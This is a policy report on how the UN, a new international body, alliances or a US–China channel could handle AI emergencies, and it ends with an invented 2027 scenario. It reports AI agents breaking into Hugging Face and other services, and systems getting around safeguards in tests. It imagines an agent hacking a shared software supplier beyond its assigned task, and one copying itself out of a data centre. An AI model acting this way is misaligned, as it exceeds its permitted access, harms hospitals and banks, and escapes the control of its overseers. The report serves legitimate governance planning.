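Washington's position leaves some room for emergency coordination. Two days after Kratsios spoke, the United States agreed to a direct channel with China for AI incidents, so it does not treat every exchange of warnings as global governance. The January list of withdrawals also did not include the ITU or the IAEA, which handles nuclear warnings. The administration seems more willing to stay in technical organisations that serve a definite American interest. It might accept a UN office that only passed on warnings, particularly if nobody called the office a regulator, but it would almost certainly reject one that could judge American companies or recommend shutting down their models.

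### Does the UN perform?

People can like an institution and still think it is doing badly. In 2024 polls, 52% of Americans told Pew they had a favourable view of the UN, but only 33% told Gallup it was doing a good job.

A 2025 poll for the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, shows how much the wording matters. It covered more than 36,000 people in 34 countries and found very strong support for international cooperation. Reuters' *Poll shows huge support for global cooperation* (2025) described the grades for the UN and similar institutions as largely failing, but Devex's *Public backs global cooperation as trust in institutions falters* reported that a majority of respondents, 58%, said they trusted the UN.

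The Security Council's recent record gives people good reason to doubt it. Russia has used its veto to protect itself over Ukraine. The United States vetoed resolutions demanding a ceasefire in Gaza in June and September 2025, though the other 14 members voted for them both times. But the Council still adopted more than 40 resolutions in each of 2024 and 2025, many of them to continue peacekeeping missions or sanctions. It deadlocks mainly when a permanent member or its close partner is a party to the conflict. An AI emergency that began in an American or Chinese laboratory could easily be such a case.

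In *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues more broadly that consensus-based institutions are too slow for a fast-changing technology or an unforeseen crisis. It also argues that the UN cannot enforce its resolutions, and that any resolution on AI would be "effectively impotent" if the United States or China refused to comply.

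The last point is right about shutting down a model on American or Chinese machines. It is less convincing about warnings, which work without enforcement as long as the people who receive them want to protect themselves. The article also assumes that the UN must wait for consensus, but the February vote on the scientific panel shows that the General Assembly can act without it. Voting keeps the most reluctant government from weakening the text, as it can when consensus is required, but the United States may then ignore the stronger text.

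WHO offers some evidence that an agency can still raise the alarm after the United States has left. In May 2026, four months after the American exit, it made an unusually early declaration over Ebola. But the withdrawal forced it to cut a quarter of its staff, according to Wiredesk's *US begins process to pay $725m to UN* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting. It therefore has fewer people to send to an emergency.

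### What the UN could do without Washington

The United States could refuse to pay for a UN emergency role, refuse to cooperate with it, or both.

| Task | Without US money | Without the US government's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on warnings | Possible; other members could pay for a small office | Possible if a company, a victim or another government reports the incident |
| Convening governments | Possible | Possible, but the government with authority over most leading AI companies may stay away |
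| Judging severity | Possible, with fewer experts | Often guesswork when the records are in the United States |
| Stopping a model in an American data centre | Money makes little difference | Impossible, unless the company acts voluntarily |
| Finding copies in other countries | Possible | Mostly possible |
| A binding order from the Security Council | Money makes little difference | Impossible if the United States vetoes it |
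| Helping states without specialists | Much reduced | Dependent on China, Europe and companies |
| Reviewing the emergency afterwards | Possible | Incomplete without American records |

An American company could warn the UN even if its government did not want to take part. OpenAI wrote directly to an Australian agency about the Medicare breach, and in September OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for systems to report incidents. Companies that sell AI in Europe also have duties under EU law, so the European Commission may learn of an incident involving an American model. It could then pass on a warning if its confidentiality rules allowed.

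However, these companies depend on the US government. In June it cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and a company that expected similar treatment might hesitate to tell the UN something the White House wanted to keep quiet. The UN could build a useful warning service on voluntary reports, but it could not be sure of hearing about the worst incidents.

The UN would depend less on the United States in emergencies that began elsewhere. If a Chinese model that anyone can download were damaging hospitals in Africa and Asia, the UN could warn governments, bring them together and help them find copies of the model without any American involvement, though American specialists and cloud companies would improve the response.

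### Would a new body be trusted more?

A new body would start without debts, and its founders could leave out the veto. It would also avoid the resentment that the UN has built up over other conflicts. In Israel, 79% of people view the UN unfavourably, as do 69% in the West Bank and East Jerusalem. These opinions come mostly from the UN's part in their conflict, not from its competence in technology. An organisation that dealt only with AI might get a fairer hearing in both places.

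A new body would also face the American government's objections. Trump rejected any globalist scheme for AI, whoever ran it. More than half of the organisations on the January withdrawal list were outside the UN. They included the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their computer security, so even a narrow technical purpose did not guarantee American support.

The World Trade Organization, founded in 1995 and also outside the UN, shows that a powerful member can disable part of a newer body with stronger powers. Rulings by its appeals court took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them, an unusually strong power for an international body. But appointing judges required consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments. Since December 2019 the court has had too few judges to hear a case.

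Putting one of the AI powers in charge would probably make public distrust worse. Across 36 countries, a median of only 23% had confidence in Trump's handling of world affairs, according to Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026). According to an Associated Press report published by WRVO (2026), China was more popular than the United States in 25 of those countries and less popular in only six. But in Pew's 2025 survey, far fewer people trusted China than the United States to regulate AI. The surveys asked different questions, so their percentages are not closely comparable, but they give little reason to think that people who dislike the UN would prefer a body led from Washington or Beijing.

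Supporters of a new body could reply that it would start without a reputation, while opinions of the UN are hard to change. A new body could earn trust quickly by handling its first incident well. But it would have no established reputation to rely on if it handled that incident badly, and its first real test might be an AI emergency.

### Is the design at fault, or the rivalry?

A better-designed body would solve any problems caused by the UN's design, but not those caused by rivalry among the UN's most powerful members, who would bring the same problems to any body they joined.

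The Security Council worked better when relations between its permanent members were better. Between the end of May 1990 and May 1993, no permanent member cast a veto. In that time the Council authorised the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and sent large peacekeeping missions to Cambodia and the former Yugoslavia. The voting rules were the same as they are now, and the improvement came with the end of the Cold War.

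An organisation's design still matters, because it determines how much damage the rivalry does. Russia can veto any Security Council resolution on Ukraine, but it could not stop the General Assembly from condemning its invasion. The IAEA, whose governing board has no veto, has kept experts at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant during the war. A government without a veto can still withhold money, records or permission to visit, but the other members can carry on without it.

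Wilkinson and colleagues treat rivalry and weak institutions as separate barriers to governing AI. They argue that the United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home if it wanted to, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to the inner workings of its companies' models. They conclude that better-designed summits will not overcome this. Employing the inspectors through a new organisation would not change either government's interests.

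Distrust of the UN is therefore a better argument against relying on the Security Council than against using the UN at all. If a great power can block a task in the Council, it could usually block it elsewhere too by refusing to cooperate. A new body would have the advantage mainly when the United States and China both wanted to work together but disliked something specific about the UN, such as the number of governments involved or the restriction of its AI bodies to civilian matters. That is less likely at present, because a conservative American administration that regards global governance itself as the danger has little reason to prefer a new version of it. Fagan and Armeli report that 35% of American conservatives view the UN favourably, compared with 76% of liberals.

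### The change of Secretary-General

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council has not agreed on a successor. Its tenth secret trial vote, on 30 November, also failed, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who runs the UN's trade agency, led with 11 votes in favour and four against, but two of the votes against her came from permanent members, either of which could veto her. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had fewer supporters, but only one permanent member opposed her. Three permanent members opposed Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA and the candidate who knows most about running an international emergency centre.

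The UN Charter does not specify what happens if the Security Council cannot agree on a new Secretary-General (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*). Some diplomats expect a senior official to act as caretaker. There are two precedents. In 1950, when the Soviet Union blocked a second term for Trygve Lie, the General Assembly extended his term by three years. The Soviet government then refused to deal with him, which would be a serious problem for a Secretary-General who had to call every government in an emergency. After Dag Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, the UN had no Secretary-General for more than six weeks, until members agreed to appoint U Thant as an acting one.

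A gap between Secretaries-General would affect AI emergencies because much of what the UN can do quickly depends on the Secretary-General. Article 99 of the Charter lets the Secretary-General alert the Security Council, and the Charter does not mention a deputy. Any Council member could raise the alarm instead, but its rivals would be more likely to suspect its motives. A caretaker could have UN staff write a protocol for AI incidents, since it would bind only the UN. But an official who might be gone within weeks would find it much harder to persuade governments to name contact points or American companies to send their reports.

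## What would a new international body look like, and how soon could it work?

Most proposals for an international AI body describe an agency that would set standards, assess risks or license models. Such an agency could also respond to emergencies, but its founders would have to add on-call staff, a right to see companies' records and a rule on who may raise the alarm. How soon it could start depends mainly on whether the founders wait for a treaty. Some comparable bodies began work within a year, while the IAEA, the usual model for an AI agency, took almost four years.

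### What the proposals would do in an emergency

Chesterman and Hall, who both worked on the UN's advisory body on AI, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in July 2026. It would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build the capacity to regulate. It would also give governments a trusted forum for sharing information about the risks of advanced models, but it would not license every model. In an emergency, the forum would probably help most, because governments would already know whom to ask. The proposal includes no duty officers, no deadline for reports and no power to declare an emergency. If the agency had existed during the Medicare breach, Australia would have had specialists to consult, but OpenAI would have had no new duty to contact anyone.

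Sam Altman came closer to describing an emergency role at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He expected the world might need "something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally, and especially to respond rapidly to changing circumstances, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He did not explain who would run it or what it could order. The US-led forum he proposed in July has no emergency function.

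The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a treaty that would set out shared aims and procedures and leave specific commitments to later agreements called protocols. The UN's climate convention works this way. The first protocol would cover public safety and sort AI systems into four tiers:

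| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common international restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until adequate controls exist |

A political council would set the thresholds, a scientific commission would assess risks, and an agency would write standards and monitor compliance. The other two parts would be the laboratory and a body for settling disputes.

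If a licensed system began copying itself out of a data centre, the commission could reclassify it as an unacceptable risk, the council could decide on enforcement, and the state where the system was running would have a treaty duty to stop it. This is a stronger legal basis for containment than any other proposal contains, and it would not require a vote in the UN Security Council. But the procedure is designed for regulation, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not specify who would receive the first report or how the council would reach a decision within hours. To speed up agreement, they suggest that the convention might at first create only a conference of its members and leave the other institutions to protocols. Governments could therefore ratify the convention and still have nobody ready to respond to an emergency.

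A second paper from the same think tank proposes an institution that could start without a treaty. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) want charitable foundations to pay for 50 to 60 experts working in one place for three years. The founders could then hand the institution to the UN. The paper promises "rapid-response" support, but this means helping legislators draft AI laws quickly. The institution would also develop ways to detect harm from AI, such as automated disinformation campaigns, and that work could grow into a warning service. Harris and Deb wanted to fill the gap until a UN AI office was ready. The UN has since opened ODET, its digital technology office, which does some of what they had in mind, but not emergency work.

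Some governments have also shown interest. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), prompted partly by AI systems that had got around safeguards during tests. At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to the Finnish president's office in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission. The leaders want mandatory safety tests, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). A Finnish minister said the UN's Bridgetown summit in November had heeded the call,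 according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). Shared reporting would help in an emergency, but the leaders have committed only to the idea of an institution.

### Between the UN and a separate body

A new body could also be part of the UN system. WHO, which was created in 1948, is part of that system and has its own treaty, members and budget. An AI organisation could have any of at least five legal relationships with the UN.

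| Relationship | Example | How it begins | What it offers in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office within the UN's staff | ODET | The Secretary-General and the General Assembly agree to it | A quick start, but dependence on the UN's cash and leadership |
| Body created by the General Assembly | The Scientific Panel on AI | A majority vote | A worldwide mandate without a treaty, but no power to bind states |
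| Specialised agency | WHO, the ITU | States ratify a treaty, and the new agency makes an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which the Assembly approves | Its own budget and governing body, and whatever powers its treaty grants |
| Related organisation | The IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | States ratify a treaty, and the organisation makes a separate agreement with the UN | Much the same independence, with a direct route to the Security Council |
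| Fully separate body | The World Trade Organization, the International Energy Agency | A treaty or a political decision by the founders | Free choice of members, but no established route to the Council |

The veto applies only in the Security Council, so a specialised agency could belong to the UN system without giving any state a veto over its daily work. It would also collect its own dues, so a funding shortfall at UN headquarters would not stop its staff from working. These are two of the main advantages people expect from a body outside the UN. But a member can leave an agency without leaving the UN, as the United States did with WHO.

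If a technical body is linked to the Security Council, the Council can make its decisions binding. After a chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States and Russia agreed that Syria should give up its chemical weapons. On 27 September the OPCW's executive council adopted a plan for destroying them, and the Security Council made it binding the same day. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. This happened quickly because the United States and Russia had already agreed. Without that agreement, the OPCW could still have investigated and reported, but the Security Council would probably not have acted.

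Organisations can also move closer to the UN over time. States founded the ITU in 1865, and it became a UN specialised agency in 1947. The International Organization for Migration worked outside the UN from 1951 until 2016, when it became a related organisation. An AI body could do the same, as Harris and Deb hope, but its members and the UN would have to agree to the terms. If it had started as one bloc's project, the other bloc might refuse.

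### Treaty first or coalition first

A treaty can oblige states to report incidents, admit investigators and pay dues. But states must wait for it to be ratified, and the clause that sets when it takes effect can let one country delay it for everyone else.

The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which states signed in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, so it is still not in force 30 years later. The IAEA's founders required only 18 ratifications, including any three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, so no single power could stop the agency from opening.

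Although the test-ban treaty has not taken effect, its signatories set up a preparatory commission within two months of the first signatures. The commission now runs about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories worldwide, and its network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. But it cannot inspect a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. An interim body for AI could similarly collect and circulate warnings, but it would have no right to enter AI laboratories until its own treaty took effect.

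A coalition that starts without a treaty avoids this delay, but can struggle to become more than a series of meetings. The international AI summits began in 2023 and have hosts lined up until 2028. Yet Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the summits still relied on informal structures, an agenda set by each host and an improvised secretariat. An emergency body could not work like that, because a government in trouble has to find the same office and procedures whichever country is in charge that year.

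A framework treaty is meant to combine an early start with binding rules. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) recommends a single instrument with annexes that governments could negotiate and carry out. An annex on emergencies could contain only a definition, a contact list and a reporting deadline, and states could adopt it before settling anything about licensing or access to computing power. However, they might sign the general text, which commits them to little, and never finish the annex.

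### Who may declare an emergency

The founders could give the power to declare an emergency to the body's director, a committee of experts, member governments or an automatic trigger. A director can act within minutes, but may raise a false alarm or come under pressure from a large member. Experts bring knowledge, but a committee can split, as WHO's did over COVID-19. Governments have the most authority, but also the strongest political reasons to delay. An automatic trigger avoids argument at the time, but somebody still has to decide whether the event has crossed the threshold.

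It would help to separate three decisions that people often treat as one. A warning prompts governments to check their systems, and a mistaken one wastes some of their time. A declaration of emergency might release money and experts. An instruction to suspend a service could harm the hospitals and businesses that use it. A director could safely issue warnings on their own authority, but would need more support to declare an emergency or order a suspension.

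The Chemical Weapons Convention has a useful rule for decisions that governments are tempted to delay. Any member can request a surprise inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Blocking it takes 31 votes, so the accused state cannot stop the inspection with the support of a few allies. An AI body could use the same rule for emergencies. Its director would declare an emergency, and the declaration would stand unless a large majority voted to cancel it.

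However, no state has requested such an inspection since the convention came into force in 1997. Members have been unwilling to accuse one another so openly, and perhaps to risk finding nothing. A rule for faster decisions achieves little if nobody wants to use it, which is a reason to let the director act without waiting for a complaint.

### Votes, and whether the largest powers can block

Drafting a statute without a formal veto is easier than persuading Washington and Beijing to accept it. The IAEA's founders compromised by letting its board decide most questions by simple majority, but reserving seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The leading powers are therefore always on the board, but none can block a decision alone.

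Weighted voting would give the United States and China more influence. At the International Monetary Fund, the biggest decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States holds about 16.5%, enough to block them. Suppose an AI body allocated votes by each country's share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, which is roughly 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else combined. Under simple majority rule, the United States could decide everything. If decisions needed 80%, the United States would need allies to pass a measure but could block one alone, while China would need allies even to block one. China could block measures by itself only if the threshold were above 85%. Computing power is so concentrated that no threshold would satisfy both countries and leave the rest with much influence.

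A double majority would be fairer, because it could protect both the many countries at risk and the few that own the machines. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, can require the support of 60% of its members and of members providing 60% of its contributions. A similar rule in an AI body would let the United States block any measure, so the founders should require a double majority only for containment and not for warnings.

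An outvoted country can still refuse to carry out a decision, so the voting rules matter most for tasks the other members can do without it, such as publishing a finding or searching their own networks for copies of a model.

### Company records and secrets

An international body would need evidence held mostly by companies, which don't sign treaties. The usual solution is for each member state to pass a law requiring its companies to cooperate. The OPCW's inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants under such laws. For AI, members could require developers to keep agents' logs for a fixed period, report serious incidents and admit the body's investigators. António Guterres appears to want duties of this kind. According to Xinhua, he told the Security Council in November that companies that build AI had to be held accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines already were.

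In countries that did not join, the body would need contracts with companies, or members could make cooperation a condition of selling AI in their markets. Contracts are quicker to arrange, but a company could end one when it became inconvenient. A condition on sales is stronger if the members include a market as large as the European Union, but it would help less with models that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, where the July 2026 break-in began.

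Even states that accept inspections set limits on them. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. The US government would probably demand at least as much protection for its AI companies. Investigators might have to study an agent's logs on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions. This would protect trade secrets, but other governments would have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

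An office that stored details of models' weaknesses would also attract spies. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague with equipment for hacking the OPCW's wireless network. The organisation was then working on the case of a former Russian spy poisoned in England. An AI body would be safer if it kept as few secrets as possible and left sensitive records with the companies, which would be legally required to preserve them. But if a company was under suspicion, the body would need a secure copy before anyone could alter the original.

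### Money and staff

Harris and Deb's team of 50 to 60 could staff a round-the-clock emergency desk with 16 or so people and still have more than 30 left for analysis. They expected the institution to cost "tens of millions" of dollars over three years. At $30 million, a team of 55 would have about $180,000 per person per year for salaries, travel and offices. That is modest for specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, so the body would probably have to borrow some staff from national AI institutes.

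Foundations can pay sooner than parliaments. In 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion from the UN, the media owner Ted Turner promised the organisation $1 billion. But an organisation can come to depend on its donors. Harris and Deb cite figures showing that the Gates Foundation gave WHO $531 million in 2018–19, second only to the United States' $893 million. Much private wealth comes from technology, and an AI body would struggle to look independent if people with large holdings in AI companies paid its staff.

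Members' dues would look more neutral, although governments often pay late. Another option is to charge members according to their use of the technology, much as the UN's shipping agency bases dues largely on the size of each member's merchant fleet. A charge based on AI computing power would fall on the countries that create most of the risk. But the United States would then pay about three-quarters of the budget, making the body more dependent on one member than the UN is now. Capping any one member's share would solve that problem but raise dues for everyone else.

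### How long it takes

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The Soviet Union initially refused to take part, so the United States began drafting a statute with seven friendly countries. The Soviet Union changed its position in 1955, and 12 countries, including the Soviet Union and India, revised the draft in 1956. That October, 81 countries approved it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being on 29 July 1957, nearly 44 months after Eisenhower's speech.

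After it opened, the agency did not carry out its first inspection until 1962, and it had no treaty on reporting accidents until 1986, after Chernobyl. Altman's comparison therefore suits inspections and technical standards better than rapid response.

Some other bodies started faster, and others more slowly. The International Energy Agency's board first met 11 months after Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, called for cooperation among oil-importing countries in December 1973. The agency's members applied their agreement provisionally while parliaments were still ratifying it. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in July 1989 without a treaty, and the task force issued its first standards nine months later. The OPCW could not start until enough countries had ratified the treaty they had signed, which alone took more than four years.

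The UN's scientific panel found that the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The last column below shows how much that length would grow during each founding period if that pace continued. For example, doubling every seven months for 44 months would multiply the length by 2^(44/7), or about 80.

| Body | Period measured | Months | Growth in AI task length over the same period |
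|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Action Task Force | G7 decision to first standards, 1989–90 | 9 | 2 to 5 times |
| International Energy Agency | Proposal to first board meeting, 1973–74 | 11 | 3 to 7 times |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Global Digital Compact to preliminary report, 2024–26 | 21 | 8 to 38 times |
| IAEA | Proposal to opening, 1953–57 | 44 | 80 to 2,000 times |
| OPCW | Signature to opening, 1993–97 | 51 | 160 to 6,900 times |

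The comparison shows why founders should not write technical thresholds into a treaty. By the time the treaty took effect, they could describe systems that nobody used any more. A treaty could instead fix the duties and let a majority of members update the thresholds in an annex. The last column is not a forecast, because the trend may slow down, and an agent that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

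The agency that Chesterman and Hall proposed in July 2026 would open in March 2030 if it took as long to set up as the IAEA did, or in June 2027 if it took as long as the International Energy Agency. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a recent example of the slower path. Talks began in spring 2022, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) by the Berlin think tank GPPi, and the convention opened for signature in September 2024. It sets rules on human rights and democracy but creates no emergency service.

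These cases suggest that a group of willing governments could have a small warning desk working in about a year, though that is very little time for a treaty. The desk could start somewhat sooner if an existing organisation provided the offices and secure communications. A body with a worldwide mandate from the General Assembly might take two years, and one with legal rights to inspect companies would probably take four or more. Guterres wants a framework by November 2027, but he has only asked member states to begin discussions, according to a UN News report on allAfrica (2026).

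Slower AI development would give the founders more time. Stokel-Walker reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies support the idea but haven't worked out the details. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The founders would be unwise to design an institution that depends on a slowdown.

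### Objections to a new body

Critics can fairly complain that the world already has too many AI forums. A new agency would have to agree on a division of labour with the UN's panel, ODET, the ITU and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Chesterman and Hall reply that their agency would give the network's work a global home. That would reduce duplication in testing but not in emergency response, since neither the network nor their proposed agency has an emergency function. A new body would be easier to justify if it began with work that nobody does now, such as receiving warnings at night, and left research and general debate to the existing forums.

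A more basic objection is that Washington would oppose a strong new body for the same reasons it opposes a stronger UN role. The Brussels Times reported that at a meeting Trump called in September, AI executives signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. This is a good reason to doubt that inspectors will enter American laboratories soon. The objection applies less to a warning desk, because other governments could set one up without American consent.

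The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, doubts that anyone can govern AI globally. In July he told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that algorithms were too complex for one body to follow developments in Russia, China and the United States. He preferred some common criteria and direct work with the leading companies to secure minimum guarantees. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, also considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru. Inspectors cannot count the copies of a publicly downloadable model the way they can weigh uranium.

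Both men are discussing control of the technology, however. An emergency service only needs to learn quickly about the few models that are causing harm. Grossi's minimum guarantees from companies could include a promise to report those models.

Founders also tend to design an organisation to suit themselves. At the International Energy Agency, votes depend partly on how much oil a country consumed in 1973, which gave the United States by far the largest share of votes. An AI body founded by rich countries could similarly count only events that affect rich countries as emergencies. Opening membership to all states would help only if newcomers could change the rules. The founders could promise to review the voting rules after three years and, from the start, give some board seats to countries that use AI without producing it.

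Finally, a coalition would lack the UN's universal standing. Guterres asked for a "globally inclusive" framework, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), which a group of 20 governments would not be. Chesterman and Hall accept this at the start and expect the coalition to build legitimacy over time. Until then, it could still warn non-members, but they would have no say in what counted as an emergency.

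### Starting without Washington and Beijing

Chesterman and Hall consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but do not want them to "hold the entire process hostage" at the outset. They say Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states could begin the process. They see AI governance mainly as a conflict between public authority and private companies, and less as one between East and West.

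The incidents of 2026 partly support that view. OpenAI's agents broke into systems without any government's involvement, and the company's delays kept Australia from learning about the break-ins. But in June the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, which shows that relations between states also determine what a company may share. A coalition could not treat American companies as independent of the US government.

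The ban on anti-personnel landmines is a successful precedent for going ahead without the great powers. In October 1996, Canada invited other countries to negotiate the ban. The United States, China and Russia stayed out, but 122 countries signed the treaty 14 months later. In July 2026, diplomats and scientists in Geneva discussed the ban as a possible model for AI at the launch of the Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), which proposes a global compact on extreme AI risks before a crisis forces governments to act.

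The comparison with the landmine ban has limits. Each country that joined the ban could remove its own mines, which made people living near them safer whatever the United States did. A middle-power AI coalition would have at most about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and the most dangerous systems would probably be elsewhere. The ban has also weakened as members' relations with Russia, which never joined, worsened. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, left the treaty in January 2026, eight months before its president launched the call for control of AI.

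Members of a coalition could still warn one another, pool their investigators, protect their own hospitals and power grids, and order local data centres to stop a runaway agent. They could also require companies that sell AI in their countries to report incidents to the coalition. But the coalition could not compel an American or Chinese laboratory to switch off a model at home, or to hand over records about a model it had never sold abroad. Chesterman and Hall's list includes no African or Latin American country, so the founders would have to recruit more widely to avoid creating another exclusive group.

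The IAEA's history gives some hope that the United States and China would join later, because the Soviet Union joined the negotiations after other countries had started drafting the agency's statute. But the United States led that first group, and it had nuclear materials and knowledge that other countries wanted. A coalition of middle powers would have to offer Washington and Beijing something else. The most plausible offer is early warning from dozens of countries whose networks neither power can monitor openly, but the coalition would have to run a working service before either had much reason to want it.

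## How would the same emergency unfold under each arrangement, and can they be combined?

A direct line between Washington and Beijing would matter most in the first hour of an AI emergency, before either government knew what had happened. An alliance would probably find the cause soonest, and the UN would reach the most victims. This suggests combining the arrangements, but only if someone is clearly responsible at each stage.

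### An invented scenario

The following events and timings are invented. At 9 a.m. in Beijing on a weekday in late 2027, card payments begin to fail in China, Germany and Kenya, and hospitals in all three countries lose access to patient records. It is evening in Washington and before dawn in Berlin and Nairobi.

Nobody knows it yet, but the cause is an AI agent that an American company developed and a customer set to work on a routine task. The agent has broken into a software supplier that the banks and hospitals share, and is damaging its systems. The agent runs partly on the developer's servers in the United States and partly on machines the customer rents in Malaysia. Chinese investigators trace the disruption to American and Malaysian addresses and suspect a US attack.

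For a fair comparison, suppose each arrangement has had about a year to prepare, but none has gained new power over the US or Chinese government.

| Arrangement | What exists by then | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| UN option | A coordinator with staff on duty day and night, and a contact point in nearly every country | Any duty on companies or states to report |
| New body | 30 members, including Germany, Kenya and Malaysia; a director who can declare an emergency; a reporting duty on companies that sell AI to members | The United States and China |
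| Alliance-based framework | The G7's proposed high-level group, with duty officers and shared intelligence | China, Kenya and Malaysia |
| Bilateral channel | Officials in both capitals who answer at any hour | All other countries |

### The first hour

After one hour the arrangements barely differ, because nobody has yet asked the developer what is wrong. Its staff may have an alert they don't understand. The duty officer at the UN or the new body may have had a call from Nairobi or Berlin, and can warn other countries that hospitals and banks are failing in more than one place, but can't tell them what to switch off. The G7's officers are comparing intelligence, and may suspect China if they haven't heard that Chinese hospitals are affected too.

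The direct line would help with the most urgent danger, retaliation. A Chinese official would ask whether the United States was responsible, and an American official would deny it, truthfully as far as he or she knew. A denial is weak evidence, but the call would give Beijing a reason to wait for a better answer. There is a precedent from the Six-Day War in June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going to its aid.

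### Company time and diplomatic time

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A company with such a system could complete that step well within the scenario's first hour, while the UN General Assembly has 24 hours to open an emergency session.

However, the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In July 2026, a week passed between the end of the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. Faster recognition could have saved days, far more than the seconds a faster switch would have saved. OpenAI's system also covers only the company's own jobs, while part of the agent in the scenario runs on machines that a customer rents in another country.

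Once a company understands what has happened, it can take far-reaching steps without consulting any government. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after the July incident, in which its models hacked Hugging Face and four other, unnamed services. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train models by trial and error, stayed on hold after that.

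Legal reporting deadlines are much longer than 35 seconds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer could meet all of these deadlines and still report after the worst of the damage.

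### The first day

| Arrangement | Who knows | Who may act | What stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN option | Nearly every government knows of the failures; the developer may recognise its agent from the UN's warning | The Secretary-General can alert the Security Council; Malaysia can inspect the data centre | The Council cannot order anything unless both Washington and Beijing allow it |
| New body | Its members know, and the developer has received a formal question | Malaysia can shut down the rented machines; the director can declare an emergency | Washington may tell the developer not to answer |
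| Alliance-based framework | American officials and the developer, probably before anyone else | The developer can stop its own servers; Washington can ask Malaysia for help | Malaysia wants evidence, Kenya hears late, and Beijing distrusts the allies' account |
| Bilateral channel | Washington, once it has found the developer, and then Beijing | The developer can stop its own servers | Neither government can shut down the machines in Malaysia |

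The agent keeps running until somebody compares the victims' records with the developer's. Germany's cyber agency would probably send its records to its American counterpart at once, which gives the alliance its advantage. China would be far less willing to give the United States a description of its damaged networks.

Once Washington identified the agent, it could tell Beijing that an American product had caused the harm by accident. Beijing would be more likely to believe this than the denial in the first hour, because governments seldom admit such a thing falsely. But the admission would only establish whose agent it was. Chinese officials might still suspect that someone had sent it deliberately, and ask for records that Washington did not want to show them.

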